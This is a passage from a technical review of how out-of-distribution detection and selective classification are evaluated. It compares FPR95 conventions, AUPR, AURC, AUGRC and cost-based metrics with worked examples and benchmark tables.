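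Both conventions are common. Liang and colleagues count ID images as positive, while Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count OOD examples as positive because they want to catch nearly all anomalies with few false alarms. The OpenOOD benchmark switched from ID positives in *OpenOOD* (2022) to OOD positives in its successor by Zhang and colleagues.

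Recent papers still disagree on whether ID or OOD is the positive class. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID as positive, whereas *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) and *What Information Matters?* (2026) report the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Among software libraries, pytorch-ood gives OOD inputs the label 1 (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*), while detectors gives that label to ID inputs.

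Some papers use other names for the same quantities. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) count ID as positive but report the share of ID examples rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD examples. They call this rate FNR@95 and note that Hendrycks and colleagues call it FPR@95. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) counts OOD as positive and reports the share of OOD inputs caught when 5% of ID inputs are wrongly flagged. Apart from ties and rounding, this equals 100% minus the FPR95 of Liang and colleagues, so A would get 0% and B 60%.

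The safest way to tell which convention a table uses is to check whether the 95% refers to ID or OOD inputs, because the declared positive class can mislead. Cai and colleagues count OOD as positive for AUPR, but their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at a threshold set on ID scores. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of medical images, declares OOD samples positive but describes FPR95 as the rate when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified, which fits the convention that treats ID as positive.

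If a paper's text is unclear about which convention it uses, the code may show it. Otherwise, a reader can recompute a simple baseline such as MSP on the same network and data under both conventions and see which result matches the table. Small test sets allow a quicker check. With 124 OOD images, the share accepted can be 40.3% or 41.1% but nothing in between, so a single-run result of 40.7% must be a share of the ID images.

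### Two definitions of detection error

Detection error has a similar ambiguity. It averages the share of ID inputs rejected and the share of OOD inputs accepted, as if the two classes were equally common. Liang and colleagues compute it at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs:

$$P_e = 0.5 \times 5\% + 0.5 \times \text{FPR95}$$

This version adds no information beyond FPR95, since one determines the other. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) instead takes the lowest value over all thresholds, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* also uses a minimum.

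In the example, the detection error at the fixed threshold is 52.5% for A and 22.5% for B, while the minimum detection error is 5% for A and 20% for B, so the choice of definition again reverses the order. It also makes a large difference to published numbers. For one CIFAR-10 network with MSP, DeVries and Taylor report an FPR95 of 44.9% and a detection error of 12.8% on shrunken TinyImageNet images. With the formula of Liang and colleagues, the same FPR95 would give a detection error of about 25%.

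### AUPR and the ratio of the classes

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are positive. To compute AUPR, the evaluator goes down the list from the most positive-looking input and records precision and recall at each distinct score. Cai and colleagues use a common version called average precision:

$$\text{AUPR} = \sum_{j} (R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j$$

Here $P_j$ and $R_j$ are the precision and recall after including every input with the $j$-th distinct score, so tied inputs enter together. Without ties, the formula is the average of the precision values at each positive input.

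If OOD is the positive class, the list starts at the lowest confidence. A's list begins with 2 ID images followed by all 20 OOD images, so the precision values at the OOD images are 1/3, 2/4, 3/5, up to 20/22, and their average is 0.78. B's list begins with 12 OOD images, which give twelve values of 1. The remaining eight values run from 13/28 to 20/35, and the average of all twenty is 0.81. B therefore has the higher average, even though A has a much higher AUROC. If ID is the positive class, A has the higher average, 0.95 to B's 0.70.

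*Resolving power* (2023), a study of metrics such as AUROC and AUPR, explains when these two can rank detectors differently. The rankings agree if one detector's curve lies above the other's everywhere. If the curves cross, the rankings can differ, and AUPR favours the detector with fewer false positives among its highest-scored examples.

AUPR also depends on how many inputs of each class the test set contains. Suppose the test set holds ten copies of each ID image, 200 in all, and the same 20 OOD images:

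| Test set | AUROC of A | AUROC of B | AUPR of A | AUPR of B | AUPR of a random score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 ID, 20 OOD | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.81 | about 0.50 |
| 200 ID, 20 OOD | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.64 | about 0.09 |

The AUPR values in the table use OOD as the positive class. Repeating every in-distribution input ten times doesn't change AUROC or FPR95, because both depend only on the fraction of each class that scores above a threshold. Precision falls because each false alarm is then counted ten times.

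DeVries and Taylor found shifts of this size when they tested MSP on CIFAR-10, first against iSUN alone and then against five pooled OOD datasets. The pool contains almost five times as many images as the CIFAR-10 test set.

| OOD data | AUROC | AUPR, ID positive | AUPR, OOD positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iSUN (8,925 images) | 92.8% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Five datasets (48,925 images) | 92.9% | 73.3% | 98.1% |

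In misclassification detection, AUPR also depends on how many errors the classifier makes. Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUPR for errors of 43% on CIFAR-10 and 62% on CIFAR-100, although AUROC was lower on CIFAR-100. Errors were much more common on CIFAR-100, where the network misclassified 21% of test images, compared with 5% on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Gimpel print the AUPR of a random score beside each result so that readers can see this difference. For OOD detection, Hendrycks and colleagues fix the ratio at one OOD example for every five ID examples.

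### Is AUPR better when outliers are rare?

*What Information Matters?* recommends AUPR when OOD inputs are rare, arguing that AUROC can look too optimistic. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the general claim that AUPR is the better metric for imbalanced data, though it accepts that precision may be closer to what a user cares about. AUROC has the same probabilistic meaning at any class ratio, and the purpose of the evaluation determines whether a metric should depend on that ratio.

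Precision is certainly informative, but a benchmark's class ratio usually reflects the sizes of the datasets, not how often outliers will occur in use. A user who can estimate the share $\pi$ of inputs that will be OOD can compute the precision directly from two rates:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{share of OOD caught}}{\pi \times \text{share of OOD caught} + (1-\pi) \times \text{share of ID flagged}}$$

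At the threshold where A catches 95% of OOD images and flags 10% of ID images, its precision is 90% if half of all inputs are OOD. If 1% are OOD, its precision is 9%, so about ten of every eleven alarms are false. Precision calculated at the OOD ratio a user expects is more useful to them than an AUPR measured at a different ratio.

Some evaluators balance the classes instead. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs each anomalous score with a clean score from the same time step, so that a random detector gets 0.5 on both AUROC and AUPR. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) draws 140 OOD scans at a time, matching its 140 ID scans, to make AUROC meaningful. AUROC doesn't need this balance, and using fewer scans makes each estimate noisier,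 though averaging over repeated draws removes some of the added noise.

### Sampling error

A different sample of test images would give a different result. If a detector accepts a share $p$ of $n$ independent OOD images at a fixed threshold, the standard error of that share is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The number that counts is the size of the class whose rate is being measured, not the size of the whole test set. Here is the error for a rate of 50%:

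| Inputs being counted | $n$ | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OOD images in NINCO, a test set for ImageNet classifiers | 5,879 | 0.65 points | ±1.3 points |
| Errors by a classifier with 95% accuracy on 10,000 images | 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| Errors by a classifier with 98.76% accuracy on 10,000 images | 124 | 4.5 points | ±8.8 points |

Misclassification detection gets harder to measure as classifiers improve, because better classifiers make fewer errors. A two-point lead in FPR95 would be meaningful on NINCO, but it would be very weak evidence that one score is better when measured on 124 errors.

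The formula doesn't account for uncertainty in the threshold. That uncertainty is small when the threshold comes from thousands of ID images or correct predictions. Under the reverse convention, the threshold comes from the OOD inputs or the errors. With 124 errors, 95% recall allows only 6 misses, so a few unusual errors can move the threshold and change the result a lot.

AUROC has a similar formula. For each ID image, compute the share of OOD images that it outscores, and for each OOD image, the share of ID images that outscore it. If $s_{\text{ID}}$ and $s_{\text{OOD}}$ are the standard deviations of these two sets of shares, then approximately

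$$\text{SE}(\text{AUROC}) = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{ID}}^2}{n_{\text{ID}}} + \frac{s_{\text{OOD}}^2}{n_{\text{OOD}}}}$$

This gives about 0.07 for A and 0.09 for B. If the two detectors had been tested on separate sets of images, their gap of 0.20 would be only 1.7 standard errors, too little to be confident that A is better.

Comparisons usually use the same images for every score, and this often makes the difference between two scores more precise than either result alone. Suppose score C accepts 250 of 500 wrong predictions and score D accepts 225, a difference of 5 points. Treating these as separate samples gives a standard error of 3.2 points, so the difference could easily be chance. But suppose C and D both accept 200 of the errors, C alone accepts 50 and D alone accepts 25. Only the 75 disagreements matter, and the standard error falls to 1.7 points:

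$$\text{SE}(\text{difference}) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{500}\sqrt{50 + 25 - \frac{25^2}{500}} \approx 0.017$$

Publishing the score of every test input would let readers do this calculation, which a table of averages doesn't allow.

The bootstrap works for any of these metrics. The evaluator draws a new test set from the old one with replacement, recomputes the threshold and the metric, and repeats this many times. Using the same draws for all scores keeps the comparison paired. The resampled units should be independent. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* resamples whole trained agents, ten per environment, because the thousands of scores from one agent aren't independent. A hospital with several scans per patient should resample patients for the same reason. Resampling test images for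 a single trained classifier also leaves out the variation between training runs.

FPR95 tends to separate methods less clearly than metrics that use all thresholds. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared 20 scores in 48 settings and counted how many were statistically indistinguishable from the best. On average, 4.1 scores tied for first place on FPR95, compared with 2.5 on AUGRC, a metric that averages over all coverages. FPR95 mostly added ties rather than changing the winners, since the AUGRC winner was among the FPR95 winners in 83% of settings.

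### Fixing the threshold before the test

FPR95 normally uses a threshold set from the test data, but a real user has to choose the threshold before seeing the inputs. Cai and colleagues set it from the scores of the in-distribution test nodes, and *OOD-RL-Bench* sets it from the anomalous test scores.

If the threshold depends only on ID data, this makes little difference as long as the ID data stay the same. A threshold that accepts 95% of 1,000 held-out ID images will usually accept between 93.6% and 96.4% of new ones. A threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs is harder to set in advance, because setting it requires OOD data and each OOD dataset needs its own threshold. A table with six OOD datasets then reports results at six separately chosen thresholds. DeVries and Taylor pool their real-image OOD datasets for this reason, so that a single threshold has to work for all of them.

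With a threshold fixed beforehand, the evaluator has to report both the share of ID inputs accepted and the share of OOD inputs accepted, since neither is 95% by construction. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of ID scans at one hospital, but accepts 80% of ID scans and 20% of OOD scans at a second hospital with a different scanner. Computing FPR95 on the second hospital's data would lower the threshold until 95% of its ID scans passed, and might give 45%. Reporting only FPR95 would omit the main problem, which is that the detector in use rejects one in five ID scans at the second hospital.

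Cai and colleagues describe a version of conformal calibration that sets the threshold from held-out ID scores and guarantees that the average chance of rejecting an ID input stays below a chosen level. The guarantee requires that the calibration and test inputs come from the same distribution and that the score was not fitted to either. So it would not cover the second hospital, and it does not limit how many OOD inputs are accepted.

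A detector can also have a high AUROC even when its threshold is hard to set. A detector that gives every ID image a confidence of 0.9 and every OOD image 0.1 has an AUROC of 1, but so does one that gives them 0.51 and 0.50. With the second detector, a small error in the threshold could cause every image to be accepted or rejected. The pytorch-ood library includes a metric that reflects this difference. It plots the share of ID inputs flagged and the share of OOD inputs missed against the threshold, then averages the areas under the two curves. If the thresholds run from 0 to 1, the result is 0.10 for the first detector and 0.495 for the second, where lower is better.

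However, this metric depends on the scale of the score. Stretching the range between 0.50 and 0.51 would improve the result without changing the order of any two inputs. A comparison of MSP with energy therefore depends partly on how the evaluator rescales them. Setting each threshold on held-out data and measuring how much performance drops is more direct.

In a test with CIFAR-10, DeVries and Taylor compared MSP with their learned confidence value. They set the threshold once with OOD images and once with misclassified ID images as a substitute. The table shows the detection error on the pooled OOD datasets.

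| Network | MSP, threshold from OOD images | MSP, threshold from ID errors | Learned confidence, threshold from OOD images | Learned confidence, threshold from ID errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet | 11.6% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 12.4% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | 11.7% | 12.3% | 9.1% | 10.8% |

Without access to OOD images, MSP's results worsened by at most 0.6 points and those of the learned confidence by 0.9 to 1.8 points, which reversed their order on DenseNet.

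## Metrics that also count the classifier's accuracy

Methods that change the classifier's predictions each have a different set of errors to detect, so their AUROC_f values are not directly comparable. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst et al., 2026) likens this to comparing two systems on two different datasets.

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and its confidence score has an AUROC_f of 0.80. A new training method causes 10 extra errors, all with very low confidence, and changes little else. Half of the 20 errors now score below every correct prediction, so AUROC_f rises to about 0.90, even though the classifier gets 10 fewer images right and its score detects the original errors no better than before.

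FD-Shifts contains a real case. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Its original publication reported a higher AUROC_f than Monte Carlo dropout with the softmax score, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate:

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | AUROC_f | AURC × 1,000 (lower is better) |
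| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9% | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100, Monte Carlo dropout | 75.5% | 87.5% | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConfidNet | 94.3% | 94.2% | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout | 94.5% | 94.1% | 5.23 |

ConfidNet has the better AUROC_f on both datasets, but Monte Carlo dropout has the better AURC, which depends on both the errors a method avoids and those it detects. On CIFAR-100, the dropout classifier made about 200 fewer errors on the 9,000 test images.

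### AURC on ten predictions

To compute AURC, sort the predictions from most to least confident, find the selective risk after accepting the first one, the first two and so on, and average the results:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident predictions}}{k}$$

Suppose two of ten predictions are wrong. In one ordering, the errors are at ranks 1 and 10, where rank 1 is the most confident. In the other, they are at ranks 5 and 6.

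| Predictions accepted | Selective risk, errors at ranks 1 and 10 | Selective risk, errors at ranks 5 and 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Average (AURC) | 0.303 | 0.149 |

Both orderings have 80% accuracy and an AUROC_f of 0.5, but one has twice the AURC of the other. AUROC_f is 0.5 because, in each ordering, the correct prediction outscores the error in 8 of the 16 possible pairs.

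Almost all of the difference comes from the error at rank 1. An error at rank $t$ adds $1/k$ to the selective risk at every step from $k=t$ onwards. An error at rank 1 therefore contributes 0.293 to the AURC, and one at rank 10 contributes 0.010. The errors at ranks 5 and 6 contribute 0.085 and 0.065.

With so few predictions, the result also depends on the code. Joining the ten points with straight lines, from the first to the last, gives 0.243 and 0.139 instead of 0.303 and 0.149. This difference nearly disappears with thousands of predictions, but the effect of how code handles ties can persist. Jaeger and colleagues found one public implementation that put tied predictions in an arbitrary order, which adds noise when many scores equal exactly 0 or 1. In another, the risk dropped to zero beyond the last point of the curve, which favoured methods that gave many predictions the same top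 score.

### How much one confident error weighs

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the weight of an error in a very large test set. Let $G$ be the share of predictions with confidence no higher than the error's. The rule accepts the error at every coverage $c$ from $1-G$ to 1, and at each of these the error counts in proportion to $1/c$. Its weight is therefore

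$$\int_{1-G}^{1}\frac{1}{c}\,dc = -\ln(1-G)$$

AURC is the sum of these weights over all errors, divided by the number of predictions. The weights average 1 over all predictions but have no upper limit. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, one at the 99th percentile 4.6, and one at the 99.9th percentile 6.9.

A single wrong test label can therefore change the result noticeably. With 9,000 test images, an error on the most confident prediction adds about 0.0011 to AURC. The AURCs in the CIFAR-10 rows above are about 0.0053, so one mislabelled image could account for a fifth of the total.

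*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this on CIFAR-10. It compares the confidence score from Deep Gamblers with the softmax entropy under Monte Carlo dropout. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC_f, but a worse AURC. The four most confident of its 446 errors caused the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve. Both methods made their most confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images.

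### AUGRC: the average rate of silent failures

Traub and colleagues propose replacing selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of predictions instead of the number accepted. An accepted error is a silent failure, because nobody receives a warning about it. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage.

In the ordering with errors at ranks 1 and 10, the generalised risk is 0.1 from the first prediction to the ninth and rises to 0.2 at the tenth. With errors at ranks 5 and 6, it is 0 for the first four predictions, 0.1 at the fifth and 0.2 from the sixth onwards. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero coverage, gives an AUGRC of 0.10 for both orderings.

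In a large test set, an error's weight in AUGRC is simply $G$. The most confident error therefore counts about twice as much as one at the median, whereas in AURC it can count more than ten times as much. An error at the top of 9,000 predictions adds about 0.0001 to AUGRC. (For a finite test set, the paper's appendix prints the contribution of an error at rank $t$ as $(N-t-1)/N^2$, but the sum it comes from gives $(N-t+1)/N^2$.)

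When errors simply count as 0 or 1, AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC_f:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

AUGRC is the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, the first is wrong and still has higher confidence than the second. The first term covers the case where the second prediction is correct, so the pair is in the wrong order. The second term covers the case where both predictions are wrong, and the first then has higher confidence half the time. A better score can reduce only the first term. The second term is the AUGRC of a perfect score, and only a more accurate classifier can lower it.

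Here are two systems with the same pair of numbers swapped:

| System | Accuracy | AUROC_f | First term | Second term | AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More accurate classifier | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.00475 | 0.00125 | 0.0060 |
| Better score | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.00450 | 0.00500 | 0.0095 |

Averaged over all coverages, the first system lets through 6 errors per 1,000 predictions and the second lets through 9.5. The second would need an AUROC_f of 0.989 to match the first.

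For the CIFAR-100 comparison above, the formula gives an AUGRC of 0.057 for ConfidNet and 0.053 for Monte Carlo dropout, matching the values Traub and colleagues report. Dropout is therefore better by AUGRC, as it is by AURC.

AUGRC always improves if accuracy or AUROC_f rises while the other stays the same. Some combined metrics lack this property, including F1-AUC, which averages an F1 score over all coverages. Traub and colleagues show that with a perfect confidence score, F1-AUC peaks at roughly 0.71 when accuracy is about 56%, then falls to roughly 0.61 at 100% accuracy.

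### Subtracting the best possible AURC

Excess AURC is an older attempt to isolate the quality of the score. It subtracts the AURC that a perfect score would have with the same classifier. A perfect score ranks every error last. If $r$ is the classifier's error rate, the selective risk is then zero up to a coverage of $1-r$ and equals $1-(1-r)/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The area under this curve is

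$$\text{AURC}^* = \int_{1-r}^{1}\Big(1-\frac{1-r}{c}\Big)dc = r+(1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

Jaeger and colleagues' formula for excess AURC, as printed, leaves out the first $r$ and has inconsistent signs. It is safer to get the optimal AURC by moving all the errors to the bottom of the list and recomputing. In the example with ten predictions, the optimal AURC is 0.031.

Normalised AURC goes one step further and divides the excess by the gap between a random score and a perfect one:

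$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}^*}{r-\text{AURC}^*}$$

A perfect score gets 0, and a random score gets 1 on average, whatever the accuracy.

But neither version fully removes the effect of accuracy. Suppose a score puts half of the errors at the very bottom and scatters the other half at random among the correct predictions. Its AUROC_f is then 0.75 for any classifier. The other metrics change with the classifier's error rate:

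| Error rate | AUROC_f | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.51 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.173 | 0.56 |

The excess grows sevenfold although the score detects errors equally well in both rows. Subtracting the optimum removes only the AURC that a perfect score would have. The rest comes from ranking errors incorrectly against correct predictions, and there are more chances to do this when there are more errors. Normalising removes most of this effect, but some remains because AURC's logarithmic weights depend on where the errors fall among all predictions, which changes with the error rate.

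Normalised AURC also keeps AURC's sensitivity to confident errors. It is 1.61 when the errors are at ranks 1 and 10, and 0.70 when they are at ranks 5 and 6. The first ordering looks much worse than random and the second clearly better, even though AUROC_f is 0.5 for both.

Subtracting the optimum does work for AUGRC. It leaves only the first term of the identity, and dividing that term by $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$ gives $1-\text{AUROC}_f$. A researcher who wants to measure only ranking can therefore report AUROC_f instead of either adjusted version of AURC.

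### How much the choice changes rankings

Traub and colleagues reran the FD-Shifts comparison with 13 scores on 6 datasets. They ranked the scores by AURC and by AUGRC, averaging the ranks over resampled test sets. The top three changed between the two rankings on 5 of the 6 datasets. On the original CIFAR-10 test images, the Deep Gamblers score moved from eighth place under AURC to third under AUGRC, with the same hyperparameters in both rankings.

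Some of these changes in rank reflect small differences in score. On BREEDS, the softmax score with Monte Carlo dropout fell from fourth to seventh under AUGRC, but its AUGRC was 0.00689, compared with 0.00686 for ordinary MSP, a difference of about 3 silent failures in 100,000 predictions.

The main conclusion of FD-Shifts also holds under AUGRC. No score consistently beat MSP across all the tests, although adding Monte Carlo dropout improved MSP in most settings. The choice between AURC and AUGRC seems to affect which score ranks first on a single dataset more than it affects the overall assessment of the softmax baselines.

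### Estimating AURC from a small test set

A test set gives only an estimate of the AURC that a system would have on unlimited data. In a sample of $n$ predictions, Zhou and colleagues show that the error with the $r$-th lowest confidence has the weight

$$H_n - H_{n-r}, \qquad H_m = 1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{m}, \quad H_0=0$$

This is the ordinary AURC calculation in another form. After sorting, it takes only one pass through the list. With $n=10$, the most confident error has weight $H_{10} \approx 2.93$, and dividing by 10 gives the 0.293 found earlier.

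The estimate is generally biased. On average, the sample weights are slightly too large for errors with low confidence and too small for errors with high confidence. The largest possible weight is about 2.7 with 8 predictions and 7.5 with 1,024, so a very confident error cannot receive its full weight in a small sample.

The most confident predictions are also the main source of noise. According to the paper's variance formula, with 1,000 predictions the weight of the middle one has a standard error of about 0.03, while the weight of the top one has a standard error of about 1.3. A larger test set doesn't reduce the error for the top prediction, because its exact percentile stays uncertain, but the share of errors in this region does shrink with more data. Zhou and colleagues prove that the whole estimate converges at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$, only slightly slower than an ordinary average.

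A second estimator, with weights $-\ln(1-r/(n+1))$, always gives a slightly lower value. In tests on CIFAR, ImageNet and Amazon reviews, both estimators were computed on batches of 8 to 1,024 test examples, and their estimates got closer to the value for the full test set as the batches grew. An earlier approximation called SELE stayed well below the full value and sometimes got worse with more data. The ordinary estimator is good enough for published comparisons if every method uses the same test set, but AURCs from test sets of very different sizes are harder to compare.

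### Do confident errors deserve the extra weight?

One objection to Traub and colleagues is that confident errors are worse than uncertain ones, because users are least likely to check them. For example, a doctor who reviews only the least certain half of a classifier's diagnoses will never see an error among the most certain 1%.

Putting a price on rejection makes it possible to test this reply. Suppose an accepted error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and rejecting a prediction costs $\gamma$, for instance because a person has to look at the case. The average cost is then

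$$\text{cost} = \text{coverage}\times\text{selective risk} + \gamma\,(1-\text{coverage})$$

The table gives the lowest possible cost for the two orderings of ten predictions, with the best threshold for each.

| Cost of rejecting ($\gamma$) | Errors at ranks 1 and 10 | Errors at ranks 5 and 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.10 (reject all) | 0.06 (accept 4) |
| 0.2 | 0.12 (accept 9) | 0.12 (accept 4) |
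| 0.5 | 0.15 (accept 9) | 0.20 (accept all) |

If a rejection is less than a fifth as bad as an error, the ordering with errors in the middle is better, because the user can accept the top four predictions with no errors. This agrees with its lower AURC. If a rejection is worse than that, the ordering with the very confident error is better, because the user can remove the other error by rejecting a single prediction. AUGRC gives the two orderings the same value, so it doesn't exactly match either user's preference.

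AURC's extra weight on confident errors makes sense where errors are much worse than having to take a second look, as in much of medicine. It makes less sense where rejecting predictions causes serious problems, or where the confident errors in the test set are mostly labelling mistakes. Even in medicine, AURC's particular weights come from averaging over coverages, not from an estimate of how bad errors and rejections are.

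### Metrics built from costs

If the costs are known, the simplest approach is to report the average cost itself. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent measure called utility:

$$U_\tau = \text{coverage}\times(1-\text{selective risk}-\tau)$$

A correct answer scores $1-\tau$, a wrong one scores $-\tau$, and an abstention scores 0. The utility $U_\tau$ is positive only if the share of given answers that are correct exceeds $\tau$. With $\gamma = 1-\tau$, the previous formula equals $\gamma - U_\tau$, so the two measures rank systems identically. For several values of $\tau$, the evaluator should compute the utility at each one and then average the utilities, because averaging the coverages and risks first gives a different, incorrect result.

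If the costs are unknown, the evaluator can average over a range of them. Estienne and colleagues do this with a family of metrics called ECUAS$_n$. They assume that the score is a probability of being correct, $q$, and that the user rejects a prediction whenever $1-q$ exceeds the cost of rejection. They then average the resulting cost over all values of $\gamma$, with weights proportional to $\gamma^{n-1}$. A small $n$ puts more weight on cheap rejection. With very many classes, the cost of one prediction is

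| Prediction | $n=0$ | $n=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | $1-q$ | $(1-q)^2$ |
| Wrong | $(1-q)-\ln(1-q)$ | $1+q^2$ |

The penalty for a wrong answer with 90% confidence is 2.4 when $n=0$ and 1.8 when $n=1$. At 99.9% confidence, the penalty is 6.9 when $n=0$ and 2.0 when $n=1$. Estienne and colleagues recommend $n=0$ if accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

The logarithm in the $n=0$ column is the same as in AURC's weight, with the stated confidence $q$ in place of the percentile $G$. This supports the reply in favour of AURC, since nearly the same penalty follows from assuming that rejecting a prediction often incurs little loss. However, AURC's penalty for an error depends on how the error ranks against other predictions, rather than on its stated confidence as in ECUAS$_0$.

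As a result, recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities to match observed accuracy, can improve one metric while worsening the other. Estienne and colleagues recalibrated an overconfident VGG19 network on CIFAR-100. ECUAS$_0$, scaled so that always reporting the class frequencies scores 1.0, improved from 0.97 to 0.50, while AURC got slightly worse, from 0.082 to 0.092.

The choice of $n$ can also change which model ranks higher. Before recalibration on CIFAR-10, a small ResNet20 had a better scaled ECUAS$_0$ than the more accurate but overconfident VGG19 (0.24 against 0.31) and a worse ECUAS$_1$ (0.141 against 0.127).

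The main disagreement is whether a metric should count calibration. Estienne and colleagues consider it a major flaw that AURC ignores calibration. Jaeger and colleagues argue that a user can set a threshold on validation data using the ranking alone, for example to reject 20% of cases, and doesn't need to read the score as a probability. Both positions are right for the users they describe, and Estienne and colleagues accept that their metrics may be unsuitable for someone who sets thresholds empirically. ECUAS$_n$ can also evaluate a Mahalanobis distance or an energy score only after it is converted to a probability, so the result depends partly on the conversion.

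Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection to ranking metrics in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*. When a user decides about each case by comparing its probability with a fixed cost, the outcome for one case doesn't depend on the scores of the others. But raising a correct prediction's confidence from 0.6 to 0.7 improves a ranking metric only if an error's confidence lies between those values. They prove that, whatever mix of costs the evaluator assumes, a metric with this dependence on other scores can order systems differently from their average cost in such decisions. Their proof covers the area under the retention curve and error-detection metrics, and the same reasoning applies to AURC and AUGRC.

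The argument doesn't cover a user with limited review capacity. If a clinic can review 100 scans a day, it will review the 100 least confident ones, so whether it reviews a given scan depends on the others. In this setting, AUGRC is the expected rate of silent failures if every review capacity from none to all of the scans is equally likely.

For users with per-case costs, Schneider and colleagues recommend stating a distribution over plausible costs and averaging the utility over it. Common metrics for yes-or-no decisions already imply such a distribution. Accuracy weights false alarms and misses equally, while the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, gives every cost ratio equal weight. Stating the distribution lets readers check whether it resembles their own situation.

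### Which metric to report

For post-hoc scores on one fixed classifier, AUROC_f is enough to compare rankings. Accuracy is the same for all of them, so AUGRC puts them in the same order as AUROC_f. AURC may order them differently, which is a good reason to look at the most confident errors and check their labels.

If methods change the classifier, AUGRC is the better main metric, reported with accuracy and AUROC_f to show whether an advantage comes from the classifier or the uncertainty score. AURC is still useful for comparison with older papers and where rejecting inputs does little harm. AUGRC and AURC also work with graded errors, such as how badly a segmentation misses a tumour's outline, which AUROC_f can't handle. If the losses from errors and rejections are known, the average loss at a threshold chosen on validation data is more informative than any of these metrics. ECUAS$_n$ suits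 systems whose users will read the score as a probability.

In tests with new classes, every OOD input counts as an error, so the "accuracy" depends on the size of the OOD dataset. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, MSP detected house numbers from SVHN better than it detected CIFAR-10 images, with AUROC_f values of 88.4% and 86.4%. But its AUGRC was worse with SVHN (0.334) than with CIFAR-10 (0.210), mainly because the test used 26,032 SVHN images and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A perfect uncertainty score would still have had an AUGRC of about 0.315 with SVHN. AUGRC and AURC can compare methods within one such test, but their values are a poor guide to which OOD dataset is harder.

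## Choosing and checking the test datasets

A score's AUROC or FPR95 depends heavily on the test images. To test whether a score detects new classes, evaluators usually use the classifier's test images as ID data and take OOD images from other public datasets. The OOD images should show none of the classifier's classes. They should also resemble the ID images in style and source, because otherwise a score can do well just by detecting a different camera. Many widely used datasets fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

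### The datasets in OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, has four standard tests. Each pairs one ID dataset with a near-OOD group meant to be hard and a far-OOD group meant to be easier.

| ID test data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (9,000 images) | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 (9,000 images) | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
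| ImageNet-200 (200 of the ImageNet classes) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K (45,000 images, 1,000 classes) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

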